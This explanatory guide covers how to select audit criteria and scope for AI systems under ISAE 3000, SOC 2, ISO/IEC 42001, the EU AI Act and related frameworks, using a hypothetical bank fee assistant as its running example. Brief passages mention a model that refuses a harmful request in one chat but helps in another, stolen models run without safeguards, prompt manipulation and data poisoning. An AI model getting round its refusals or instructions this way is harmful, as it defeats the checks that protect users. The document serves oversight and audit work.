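# Selecting Criteria for Auditing AI Systems

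## What audit criteria are and how they differ from the subject matter

In an audit, an independent party compares something, called the subject matter, with a set of standards, called the criteria, and reports the result to people who will rely on it. In a financial audit, the subject matter is a company's financial position and performance, and the criteria are accounting rules such as the International Financial Reporting Standards. Audits of artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly lack such ready-made criteria. Someone who wants to know whether a hiring tool is fair, or whether a chatbot gives accurate answers, has to define "fair" or "accurate" before an auditor can check.

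People in this field use the word "audit" loosely. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) note in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that it covers everything from journalists' tests of a system they cannot see inside to evaluations by a developer's own staff. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that extend beyond an AI model to the system around it in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, and found that terms, structures and methods varied widely. Accountants have a stricter, written definition.

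The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets international standards for auditors. Its general standard for non-financial matters, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), governs "assurance engagements", in which an auditor gathers enough good evidence to state a conclusion that gives other people more confidence in a claim. The board's examples of subject matter include greenhouse gas emissions, the size of a leased property, procedures for hiring staff and the fitness for purpose of a software package. Auditors who are not accountants may use the standard if they follow rules on ethics and quality control as demanding as those for accountants.

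No international assurance standard deals specifically with AI, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) does not list one. The nearest entry is information gathering on other specialised engagements, such as checks on the tagging of digital company reports. Sustainability information will move from ISAE 3000 to a separate standard for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025). AI systems remain within the scope of ISAE 3000, which regulators have already drawn on for algorithm audits. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) describes how the European Commission used it for the independent audits that very large online platforms must undergo, a choice for which Brown's own audit firm, BABL AI, had lobbied.

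### The parts of an engagement

In a hypothetical example, a bank runs an AI assistant in its mobile app. Customers ask it what an overdraft costs or what they will pay to use their card abroad. The bank says publicly that the assistant answers questions about fees correctly, and it hires an audit firm to examine that claim.

Every engagement under the IAASB standard has three parties. The responsible party, here the bank, answers for the subject matter. The auditor, called the "practitioner" in the standard, examines the claim and states a conclusion. The intended users are the people the auditor expects to rely on the report, here the bank's customers and its regulator. The auditor cannot be the responsible party or an intended user. The responsible party cannot be the only intended user, so an audit that nobody outside the bank will rely on is closer to an internal review.

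There can also be a "measurer or evaluator", who applies the criteria to the subject matter, and an "engaging party", who agrees the terms of the work with the auditor. Often one company fills both roles and is also the responsible party. The EU's rules for platform audits, available on EUR-Lex, define the auditing organisation as one that the audited provider has contracted, so there too the provider chooses its own auditor.

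Applying criteria to a subject matter produces what the standard calls "subject matter information". If the subject matter is a company's emissions, the criteria are a protocol for counting them, and the subject matter information is the published greenhouse gas statement. In an example from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, the subject matter is the allocation of royalties and the criteria are the clauses of the contract, perhaps with a side agreement on how to interpret them. For the bank, the subject matter information might be a statement that 1.5% of the assistant's answers over three months were wrong.

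The auditor looks for misstatements in that information. The IAASB defines a misstatement as a difference between the reported result and the result that properly applying the criteria would have given. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence intended users' decisions. Both definitions take the criteria as given. If the bank's criteria count an answer as correct whenever it is polite and mentions a fee, a report of 99% correct answers may contain no misstatement, even if many of those answers are wrong. The standard therefore also requires the auditor to determine whether the criteria are suitable, which includes checking that they are relevant and neutral.

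Evidence is the information the auditor uses to reach the conclusion. It must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and more of it may not make up for poor quality. Ten thousand conversations between the assistant and the bank's own testers would still be weak evidence of what the assistant tells customers. The criteria also determine what can serve as evidence. The 2018 edition of ISO 19011, a guideline for auditing management systems, defined audit evidence as verifiable information "relevant to the audit criteria", as quoted on the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit evidence* page. The last part of the engagement is a written report with the auditor's conclusion.

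### Who does the measuring

In an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor measures the subject matter against the criteria, and the auditor checks the result. The bank's staff would take a sample of conversations, mark each answer right or wrong, and report an error rate. The auditor would then look for reasons to doubt that rate, for instance by re-marking some answers, asking how staff drew the sample, and searching for conversations that were left out of it.

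In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring. The audit firm draws the sample, marks the answers and presents the error rate with its report. The IAASB concedes that the auditor is then independent of the company but not of the figure, having produced it. The work differs from compilation because the auditor also tests how the measurements are made. For a greenhouse gas statement, the auditor would calibrate the monitoring devices or test their calibration, which someone only compiling the statement would not do. For the fee assistant, the marking plays the same role as the monitoring devices. The error rate means little, whoever reports it, if two markers disagree about which answers are wrong.

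Drawing on audits of hiring software in New York, Lam and colleagues describe a similar pair of approaches, "direct assessment" and "indirect verification". They think direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping. They still base their own framework on indirect verification, partly because it is efficient for companies with internal audit teams and partly because auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the distance to judge their rigor. The second reason has some force, but it depends on the company having done competent measurement for the auditor to verify.

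The type of engagement also affects who chooses the criteria. In a direct engagement, the auditor may select or develop them. In an attestation engagement, somebody else has usually chosen them already, and the auditor has to judge that choice.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors offer two levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion that the bank's statement about its assistant "is, in all material respects, fairly stated". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and gives a weaker, negative conclusion that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the statement is materially misstated. Neither level provides certainty, because auditors test samples and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

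According to the IAASB, limited assurance can range from just above the point where it makes more than an inconsequential difference to users' confidence to just below reasonable assurance. The standard does not ordinarily expect auditors to quantify the level, so readers need the report's summary of procedures to see how much checking supports the conclusion. Two auditors of the fee assistant might word their conclusions identically even if one interviewed the development team and looked at monthly totals while the other read several hundred conversations.

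The level of assurance changes the amount of work in an audit, but not the criteria. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, and the materiality threshold is the same for both. If a bank's definition of "correct" is too vague for a reasonable assurance audit, it is also too vague for the cheaper limited assurance audit.

### Taking the bank's claim apart

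The claim "Our assistant answers questions about fees correctly" leaves open most of the decisions needed to audit it. The table separates these decisions, using placeholder figures.

| Part | What it is | For the fee assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | The thing under judgment | The assistant's answers to customers' questions about fees |
| Criterion | The condition the subject matter has to meet | An answer is correct if it gives the amount and conditions in the bank's published fee schedule on the day of the question |
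| Metric | A rule that turns observations into a number | Wrong answers as a percentage of all answers marked |
| Pass mark | The value at which the criterion counts as met | No more than 2% wrong |
| Test procedure | The steps that produce the observations | Draw customer conversations at random from a three-month period; have two people mark each answer against the schedule |
| Evidence | What the auditor relies on | The conversation records, the dated fee schedules, the marking sheets and the auditor's own re-marking |
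| Subject matter information | The result of the measurement | The bank's statement that 1.5% of answers were wrong |

The IAASB uses the term "criteria" more broadly, to include measurement methods and agreed levels of performance, such as the number of times a committee should meet in a year. In an audit report, "the criteria" may well cover the criterion, the metric and the pass mark together. It helps to keep them separate while choosing them, because each can go wrong on its own. Raising the pass mark from 2% to 5% makes the audit easier to pass without changing the meaning of "correct". Replacing customers' questions with questions written by staff weakens the evidence, even though the criterion, the metric and the pass mark stay the same.

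A criterion also has to be specific enough for an auditor to apply. Lam and colleagues define audit criteria as verifiable or observable conditions that let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion on whether the system meets them. In Brown's hiring example, an auditor can't audit the claim "the system is fair" but can check whether selection rates across demographic groups stay within a defined tolerance under a named standard. The word "correctly" in the bank's claim is also too vague to audit on its own, so the table ties it to a dated fee schedule.

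### Where the parts get mixed up

A test score is evidence of whether a criterion is met, and a common mistake is to treat it as the criterion itself. Suppose the bank's engineers keep 500 fee questions with model answers, and the assistant gets 97% of them right. If the criterion were "scores at least 95% on the fee test", the auditor could confirm it in an afternoon. But customers wanted to know about the answers they get themselves, and they may ask muddled questions about old accounts, while the test questions are short and clear. The score is useful evidence to the extent that the test resembles real use. Somebody has to show that it does, and making the score the criterion removes that requirement.

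Another mistake is to examine a policy document when the intended users care about how the system behaves. The bank may have a policy that requires staff to review the assistant's answers every month. An auditor can establish that the policy exists and meets a recognised standard for managing AI, but the assistant may still tell customers the wrong overdraft fee. Brown makes the same point about hiring, where a company with excellent governance documents can deploy a model that produces biased results. According to Brown, most requirements in the EU platform audits concerned procedures, and criteria for how the algorithms behaved were largely missing, so each audit firm had to build its own. Brown's firm works in this market and has an interest in audits of behaviour, but the distinction between policy and behaviour holds regardless. A policy is a suitable subject matter when the intended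 users want to know how the bank is run.

Auditors may also be tempted to assess the model behind an assistant instead of the whole system. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 count by Rismani and colleagues in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. The fee assistant's answers depend on both its model and whether the app gives that model the current fee schedule.

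The same document can play different roles in different audits, because its role depends on the question the audit has to answer rather than on what the document says. The bank's review policy is the subject matter if the auditor asks whether it satisfies a regulator's rules, the criterion if the auditor asks whether staff follow it, and evidence if the auditor reads it to learn how the bank catches errors.

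### Two meanings of "benchmark"

These mistakes are easier to make because "benchmark" has two meanings. The IAASB defines criteria as "the benchmarks used to measure or evaluate the underlying subject matter", and ICAEW repeats the definition. In this sense, a benchmark can be any standard of comparison, such as a law, a contract or a code of conduct. AI researchers use the word for a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Davis and colleagues use it this way when they list benchmarks as a type of evaluation, which their review excluded unless the document also mentioned auditing.

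An accountant who asks an AI team which benchmarks it applied wants to know what standard the system had to meet, but the team may answer with the name of a test set. Both can then mistake a testing tool for audit criteria. An AI benchmark combines several of the parts in the table. Its tasks belong to the test procedure, its scoring rule is a metric, and its answer key reflects someone's view, often unstated, of what makes an answer correct.

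A criterion can remain valid after a test set goes out of date. If the bank raises its overdraft fee on 1 July, the criterion "matches the published schedule on the day of the question" still works on 2 July, but the answer key for the 500 test questions is out of date. An assistant that still quotes the old fee will score better on those questions than one that has learned the new fee. It is therefore safer to call a test set an "AI benchmark" and to keep "criteria" for the standards used to judge the answers.

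### One subject matter, two verdicts

Different evaluators can choose different criteria for the same subject matter. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction. One evaluator might count the complaints that a company resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases in the three months after a first purchase.

The two measures can disagree. A mattress shop that settles every complaint would score high on the first and low on the second, because few people need another mattress within three months. The only grocer on an island might ignore complaints and still score high on the second, because its customers have nowhere else to shop. An auditor could correctly confirm every number in both cases, but a reader who saw only "customer satisfaction: high" would not know which measure the company meant.

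The same thing can happen to the bank. Suppose the published schedule sets the charge for card payments abroad at 2%, and the assistant tells customers 2%, but a fault in the billing system charges them 2.75%. The assistant's answers are correct under the criterion in the table but wrong under one that compares each answer with what the customer later paid. The regulator may want to know whether the assistant reproduces the schedule faithfully so that, if it does, the regulator can look for the fault elsewhere. A customer deciding whether to use the card on holiday needs to know what the payment will cost.

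## Deciding exactly what is being judged

An auditor who picks criteria before deciding what to judge can end up with sound questions that are irrelevant to the audit. For *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, Sewandono (2023) interviewed AI auditors at a Dutch accountancy firm who pooled questions from several frameworks and then struggled to tell which were relevant to the client. Sewandono proposed a scoping step in which auditors first ask a system's stakeholders which issues matter to them. In a mock audit of a crowd-monitoring system in Amsterdam, done from the viewpoint of the people being monitored, this step produced a shorter list of questions about privacy, transparency and fairness.

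The same criterion can also give opposite results on different objects. If the criterion is that answers match a bank's published fee schedule, the model behind the bank's assistant may fail badly when tested alone, because it has never seen the schedule. The assistant in the app may pass because it looks the schedule up. Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), says nobody can evaluate a system without "absolute clarity about the exact use case". With older software, the boundaries of the application usually determined the scope. Citrin Cooperman's *The Risks of Auditing AI Without a Rulebook* points out that AI risk instead runs along a chain of dependencies, so somebody has to decide how far along that chain the audit should go.

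### Six things an AI audit can examine

| Subject matter | What a user can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A model | What the model can do, and tends to do, under test conditions | How it behaves with the data, instructions and filters a company adds |
| A deployed system, with its data and safeguards | How the parts work together in the tested set-up | What happens with real users, or after the next update |
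| A system's outputs over a period | How often the system was right or wrong in use | Why it went wrong, and whether the rate will last |
| The controls around a system | Whether the company's checks and limits operated as designed | How many bad outputs got past them |
| An organisation's management system | Whether the company has roles, policies and a process for managing AI risk | How any particular system performs |
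| A company's public claims | Whether what the company chose to say is accurate | Anything the company did not mention |

Many audits on the market assess the organisation. KPMG's *Auditing artificial intelligence* lists reviews of a company's governance structure, its process for approving new uses of AI, and its policies. At the ICAEW event where Szpruch also spoke, Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution said that testing covers products and certification covers organisations. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, covers an organisation, so it is not evidence that a chatbot is accurate.

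An auditor checks a public claim against its subject matter, which is, strictly speaking, whatever the claim describes. But the company chooses what to make claims about, so a bank that advertises accurate answers on fees may have said nothing about its answers on mortgages.

### The test for an appropriate subject matter

Under the IAASB standard, the subject matter must be identifiable and capable of being measured or evaluated consistently against the criteria, so that an auditor can gather enough good evidence about the result. This requirement is the same at every level of assurance. Because it depends on the criteria, an auditor who later finds no suitable criteria for part of the subject matter will have to go back and narrow the subject matter.

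AI systems make both halves of the test harder to meet. Suppose a supplier replaces the model behind the fee assistant in week five of a quarter, and the bank's engineers rewrite the assistant's instructions in week nine. "The assistant" now refers to three different systems. The bank could freeze one version for the audit, but the result would be of little use in judging the next one. Or it could define the subject matter as the answers customers received during the quarter, whichever version produced them. That is closer to what customers care about, but good answers from two versions could mask poor answers from the third unless the bank keeps a dated record of the changes.

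The assistant's answers also vary, so a customer who asks twice about overdraft costs may get one right answer and one wrong one. This variation does not by itself fail the test, which concerns how consistently answers are judged. Each answer is a fixed record once given, and two markers with the same fee schedule should reach the same verdict on it.

The audit is harder if the subject matter is how the assistant answers fee questions in general, because no record contains every answer it might give. The auditor then has to ask it many questions, repeatedly, and estimate a rate. Brown says auditors have not yet settled how many runs are needed or how to treat variation between them. The IAASB also expects evidence to be less objective when information concerns the future. For both reasons, the assistant's past answers are a firmer subject matter than its general abilities.

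An auditor who accepts the work and then discovers that some of the subject matter fails the test must consider withdrawing, and cannot give a clean conclusion if they stay.

### What to pin down

A usable description of an AI subject matter fixes at least these details:

- **Version:** which model, from which supplier, and the date of every change during the period.
- **Settings:** the standing instructions the company gives the model (the "system prompt"), the filters on inputs and outputs, any memory of earlier conversations, and the rules that send some questions to a different model.
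- **Connected tools and data:** what the system can look up or do, such as reading the fee schedule or a customer's account.
- **User population:** which customers, in which languages, through which channel.
- **Period:** the first and last day.

Small changes to these details can matter a lot. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that switching on a tool, loosening a filter or routing some users to another model at certain times of day can materially change the risk, even if the underlying model stays the same. They think an accurate finding can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. If the bank sends evening questions to a cheaper model, a sample of office-hours conversations covers only one of the two systems its customers use.

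The responsible party can also choose a period that suits it. A joint paper by the American and Canadian accountants' bodies, described in Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, suggests a period of perhaps six months or a year and leaves the choice to the responsible party. The bank in the example raises its overdraft fee on 1 July, so an audit of April to June would end the day before the assistant is most likely to start quoting an outdated fee.

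### Outputs or controls

Accountants disagree about whether they can give assurance on what an AI system produces or only on the controls around it. *Can We Truly Audit AI?*, by the American accounting firm LBMC, argues that because the output of generative AI can vary, an auditor could never be satisfied that it is complete, accurate and free of misstatement. The auditor could still check controls, such as whether the company protects the model's instructions from tampering or whether staff reviewed the output as company rules require.

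Auditing controls has practical advantages. Controls leave records, and auditors already test similar ones in SOC 2 engagements, which cover security and related controls at service providers. A sound process for approving changes also stays relevant after the model changes. Many companies also buy their AI from others. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA, the American accountants' body, predicts that audits of how a system functions will be more likely at developers, while audits at the companies using it may focus more on governance.

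Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* argues for testing outputs as well as controls, using a fictional loan-approval app as its example. An auditor can examine the app's fairness through controls, by reviewing whether the lender wrote down and followed steps against bias, or through outputs, by comparing approval rates between men and women or between age groups. ICAEW's *Role of assurance in risk management* describes a similar test for a credit model, resubmitting applications with only the applicant's gender reversed to see whether the decisions change. Neither output test requires the auditor to understand the model's inner workings. Brown's examples of behaviour an auditor could examine include how well a generative system follows a content policy.

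LBMC's objection doesn't rule out every audit of outputs. No auditor can promise that every output is right, but one can check a claim that 1.5% of last quarter's answers were wrong by re-marking a sample. Variable output does make some tests unreliable. Compact recommends re-running old loan applications to confirm that the system gives the same scores, but a chatbot that words its replies differently each time could fail a strict version of that test even if every reply were correct. An audit of outputs also covers only past answers, and its sample may miss rare but serious errors. An audit of controls is a weaker check on accuracy, because a company can follow its review policy exactly while its assistant still gives wrong answers.

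The two camps also attach different levels of assurance to the same work. LBMC offers reasonable assurance on controls, whereas Compact links limited assurance to reviews of controls and documents and reserves reasonable assurance for direct tests. Under the IAASB standard, the level depends on how far the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion, so neither pairing follows from it.

The choice should depend on what the intended users need to know. A regulator asking whether the bank would catch a faulty update needs an audit of controls. Customers asking whether they can trust the answers need an audit of outputs, which usually involves some testing of controls too, because a sample is unreliable if the log it comes from is incomplete. An auditor who wants to cover both may have to combine methods from several sources. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and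 colleagues, 2026) found that few resources for evaluating AI cover both the process of building and deploying a system and the outcomes it produces.

### When a part stands in for the whole

An auditor can be right about the thing examined and still give readers a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", which means reaching a wrong conclusion by treating a partial or simplified unit of analysis as enough to judge the whole. They describe four ways it happens.

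"Portfolio blindness" means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system. A developer may also run research models, versions tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Any of these could carry more risk. "Configuration drift" means that the tested set-up differs from the live one, either from the start or after a later change.

Third, safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still help with it in another, or when software chains many of its actions together. An auditor can also make the opposite mistake, because strong safeguards can keep the risk from a worrying model low. The last way is a mismatch of security boundaries, where a company protects its public service well but its stored models badly. Someone who steals a model can run it without any of the safeguards the auditor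 assessed. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two leading AI companies have already lost research-related intellectual property to theft.

They conclude that the best level of analysis is the company as a whole, including its models and systems, computing hardware and governance. They loosely estimate that a basic audit, typically of one system, would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and still be open to several of these errors, while a broader one would cost $1 million or more. The argument for a wide scope is strong for judging whether a frontier developer manages its risks, but that doesn't mean an auditor must inspect the whole bank to check a claim about fees. A narrow audit avoids abstraction errors as long as nobody draws a wide conclusion from it.

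A scoping review by Davis and colleagues (August 2026) gives some idea of how auditors handle the connections between parts. A scoping review maps the literature on a topic without pooling its results. Davis and colleagues looked for "system integration audits", which examine how the parts of an AI system work with each other, with their surroundings, or with other AI systems. In a hospital, for example, an auditor might check whether patient records pick up formatting errors on their way into a diagnostic model, how doctors use the model's advice when deciding whom to treat first, or what happens when one AI system's summaries feed into another's risk scores.

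The reviewers searched six databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259 to screen. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 documents they kept proposed an auditing method instead of applying an existing one. While 69% assessed technical performance, only 10.3% assessed compatibility, or whether the connecting pieces work together. Almost three-quarters took an internal approach, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

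Many of the documents also presented measurements of a model as measurements of a system. One self-described audit of AI systems that classify melanoma reported only model-level figures, such as sensitivity (the share of true cases a model detects). The review included only documents that covered more than the model, so this confusion is probably at least as common elsewhere. The percentages warrant caution because they describe a small, English-language and mostly academic literature from before 2025, and commercial audits may differ.

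### Flattering scope

Companies also have reasons to leave things out. The IAASB gives the example of an organisation that asks for a report on a few programmes with good environmental results. It suggests that the auditor consider whether information on those programmes alone would meet users' needs, and whether the organisation is leaving out larger programmes with worse results.

The choice of scope can change an error rate substantially. Suppose the bank's 1.5% error rate covers only personal accounts, which generate 80% of fee questions, and the assistant wrongly answers 8% of the remaining questions, which are about business accounts. The rate for all accounts is then 2.8%. With a pass mark of 2%, the bank passes if the audit covers only personal accounts and fails if it covers all of them, even though every figure the bank published is accurate.

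A narrow scope can be legitimate. If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject matter, the standard lets the auditor report on that aspect alone, though the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the rest. In an audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics cited by Davis and colleagues, the auditors examined a single product because they lacked access to others, and they stressed the importance of knowing what they were not auditing. The reason for each exclusion matters, and the IAASB lists it among the factors to weigh when deciding whether an engagement has a rational purpose, along with any sign that the client wants to use the auditor's name inappropriately.

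The timing of a request to narrow the audit is another clue. A bank that asks to drop business accounts after the first results come in is asking to change the terms, and the auditor may agree only with reasonable justification. Even then, the auditor may not disregard evidence gathered before the change.

### The bank's subject matter, narrowed

"The assistant's answers to customers' questions about fees" was good enough to start with, but two auditors could still draw different samples from it. A tighter version reads:

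*Every answer the assistant gave in the bank's mobile app, from 1 July to 30 September, to a customer's question about the amount or conditions of a fee on a personal or business account, in any language the app offers, under whatever model and settings were live at the time.*

The audit period begins on the day the overdraft fee rises, so it includes the weeks when errors are most likely. The audit covers business accounts. It excludes conversations with the bank's own testers, who are not customers, and replies from human staff who take over a chat. It also excludes questions about whether a fee is worth paying, because the fee schedule contains no answer to them. The bank supplies a dated list of every change to the model, its instructions and its access to the schedule, so the auditor can examine the results for each version separately.

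The auditor still needs a rule for deciding which conversations are about fees. A customer who writes "Why is my balance £12 short?" may be asking about a fee without using the word. If the bank finds fee questions by searching its logs for "fee" and "charge", it will miss many of the muddled questions the assistant is most likely to get wrong. The auditor should therefore draw from all customer conversations in the period and have people decide which ones are about fees before anyone marks the answers.

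## Choosing among existing laws, standards and frameworks

Once auditors know what they are judging, they usually look for criteria that somebody else has already written. These cost less than new ones, and readers tend to trust them more than a company's own rules. ISAE 3000 lists six sources of criteria:

- laws and regulations
- recognised bodies of experts that follow a transparent process
- groups that write criteria together without such a process
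- scholarly journals and books
- businesses that develop criteria to sell
- people who design criteria for one particular engagement

Criteria from the first two sources are "established". According to ICAEW, an auditor can presume established criteria are suitable if they are relevant to what the intended users need to know, unless something indicates otherwise. For criteria from the other four sources, the auditor has to assess suitability from scratch.

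The presumption saves a lot of work in a financial audit, because nobody has to prove again that international accounting rules are complete and neutral. It helps less in AI audits, because it never covers relevance. A standard from an impeccable issuer can still be useless to a bank customer who wants to know whether the app quotes the right overdraft fee. An auditor may also be better served by criteria without the presumption, such as a journal article that defines a wrong answer precisely, than by a law that requires only "appropriate" accuracy.

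### Turning a framework into criteria

Even a well-known standard may be too general to audit against. ICAEW considers neither the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 nor the COSO framework for internal control suitable for assurance on its own. Someone must first convert ISO/IEC 27001 into control objectives specific and relevant to the company.

Suppose the bank wants assurance on the security of its fee assistant. ISO/IEC 27001 has a general provision on managing people's access to information, but the auditor needs something more definite to test. For the assistant, the provision might become the objective "only authorised staff can change the fee schedule that the assistant reads". The bank then needs controls that achieve the objective, such as a system that blocks edits from anyone outside the pricing team and a quarterly review of who belongs to that team. The auditor can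 try to make an edit from an account outside the team and ask for the records of the last two reviews.

Many of the criteria in ICAEW's examples combine existing guidance with criteria the company develops itself. For anti-bribery procedures, ICAEW suggests that the company develop its own criteria with reference to guidance from the UK's Ministry of Justice or the OECD. An auditor therefore seldom has to choose between adopting an existing standard as it is and writing criteria from scratch.

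Laws can be too vague as well. ICAEW proposes asking whether two materially different presentations of the same subject matter could both count as "properly prepared" under the law. If they could, the company's management should write a "basis of preparation" explaining how it has applied the law to its own case and why. The auditor's opinion then refers to both the law and this document. The drawback is that the company being audited writes some of the criteria it is audited against.

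AI laws vary widely in how specific they are. The rules under New York City's law on hiring tools prescribe a calculation, while some state laws on frontier developers leave each company to write its own safety framework.

### Standards for how a company manages AI

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews the organisation uses to direct its work on AI. An annex lists 38 controls. The organisation decides which apply to it and must justify any it leaves out.

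The standard requires a company to assess its AI risks, carry out internal audits and correct what goes wrong, and an auditor can check each of these processes. But it sets no error rate for any AI system. A company can meet the standard by deciding for itself how accurate a system should be, measuring its accuracy, and acting when it falls short.

A company that passes receives a certificate, normally valid for three years with yearly checks. The certificate's value depends partly on who issues it. ISO/IEC 42006, released in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). National accreditation bodies oversee these certifiers. The British Standards Institution (BSI), for instance, holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from American, Dutch and British bodies, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page. This oversight gives readers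 some reason to expect that two certifiers would treat the same company alike.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and describes outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Some outcomes concern the organisation, such as clear lines of responsibility, and others concern the AI system, such as the system being "demonstrated to be valid and reliable". NIST leaves users to decide how to demonstrate this and how reliable the system must be.

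*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser, describes the NIST framework as guidance with no direct certification path. A supplier that advertises itself as "aligned with NIST" has therefore met a test that it or its consultant designed. The framework works better as a source of control objectives, which is how ICAEW recommends using ISO/IEC 27001. The framework is under revision, and the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for changes to it. An auditor who uses it should record the version, because a report that refers only to "the NIST framework" may become ambiguous.

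### The EU AI Act and its harmonised standards

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a law, so its requirements count as established criteria. The most detailed ones apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's creditworthiness. Providers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, inform the companies that use the systems, and allow for human oversight. The systems must also achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

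That last requirement is too vague by ICAEW's test. One provider could decide that 80% accuracy is appropriate for a credit model, a competitor with a similar product could decide on 95%, and both could describe their systems as compliant. The Act requires providers to state the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use, which gives an auditor a definite claim to check, but the provider chooses the figure.

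A pass may also involve less outside scrutiny than readers assume. For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. An independent body must assess only some systems, mainly those used in biometrics or in products that already need outside approval.

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. A draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for comment that October. In November, partly because the standards were late, the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules,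 which were due to apply from August 2026.

Anyone auditing against the Act in late 2026 therefore has to check two dates before choosing criteria: when the high-risk rules start to apply to the system, and when, if ever, the Official Journal listed the standard that the provider relies on. Until the standard is listed, its finished text may be a good source of control objectives, but following it gives no presumption of compliance with the Act. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no such presumption either, because ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a harmonised standard under the Act.

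The EU's legal presumption also differs from the one in ISAE 3000, because it concerns whether a system complies with the law rather than whether the audit criteria suit the report's readers. A lender could follow every harmonised standard and be presumed compliant, but the auditor would still need other criteria if the lender's customers wanted to know how often the credit model rejects people who would have repaid.

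### SOC 2 and the AI Controls Matrix

SOC 2 examinations of service providers use the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every examination covers security, and the company chooses which of the other four areas to add. For a type 1 report, the auditor considers whether the controls are well designed at a given date. For a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period.

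The SOC 2 criteria are fairly general, and each company designs its own controls to meet them. One complaint is that two companies can therefore both receive a clean report, meaning one without reservations, even though their AI controls differ greatly. For example, the criteria require a company to test and approve changes to its systems. One supplier might run a thousand customer questions through every new version of its model and block the release if the results get worse. Another might have a manager read a summary and sign a form. If each control fits the company's stated objectives and staff follow it, both auditors can reach the same conclusion.

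A buyer can see the difference in a type 2 report, which lists the controls and the auditor's tests of them. But a procurement team that asks only whether a supplier "has SOC 2" is unlikely to study that list.

*AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes an October draft that would reorganise the criteria, merge overlapping ones and add requirements where the AICPA sees a need for more attention. The draft's new "points of focus" on AI cover AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation (wording a request so that the model ignores its instructions), data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data), disclosure of AI-generated outputs, management of training data, and the risks of automated decisions. The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on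 or after 31 December 2027, and companies may adopt them earlier.

The draft will probably only partly address the complaint. Under the existing criteria, points of focus help a company and its auditor consider whether a criterion is met, but the company doesn't have to satisfy each one. If they keep that role, a company with an AI product will find it harder to leave model monitoring out of the discussion, but it will still decide what monitoring means. A supplier that checks a sample of answers once a year and one that checks every day could both say they have addressed the point.

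In November 2026, the AICPA also asked for comments on its criteria for describing a company's system in a SOC 2 report, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). This less prominent consultation may help readers just as much, because buyers learn from the description what the auditor examined. KPMG lists the description, risk assessment and the skills of the audit team among the parts of a SOC report that a provider's use of AI can affect. If two suppliers have to describe their AI in comparable detail, a buyer can compare their controls even where the criteria allow those controls to differ.

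The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, offers a more detailed catalogue of controls. Its AI Controls Matrix, first released in July 2025, contained 243 control objectives in 18 domains. The alliance supplements the matrix with audit steps for different roles in the AI supply chain. *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* includes steps to confirm that a customer's procurement policies and contracts state what audits its suppliers must undergo, and to examine how the customer monitors employees' use of AI tools in the cloud. *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* includes steps to look for records of penetration tests (simulated attacks) by independent specialists, and to check that application controls undergo an independent audit at least every 12 months.

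These steps are more specific than the Trust Services Criteria, so two auditors are more likely to look for the same thing. But many of the steps only establish that a review took place. For example, an auditor could mark the penetration test as done without learning whether the testers got in. A company can publish its own assessment against the matrix in the alliance's public registry or obtain one from an outside party, and the two deserve very different levels of trust.

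### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

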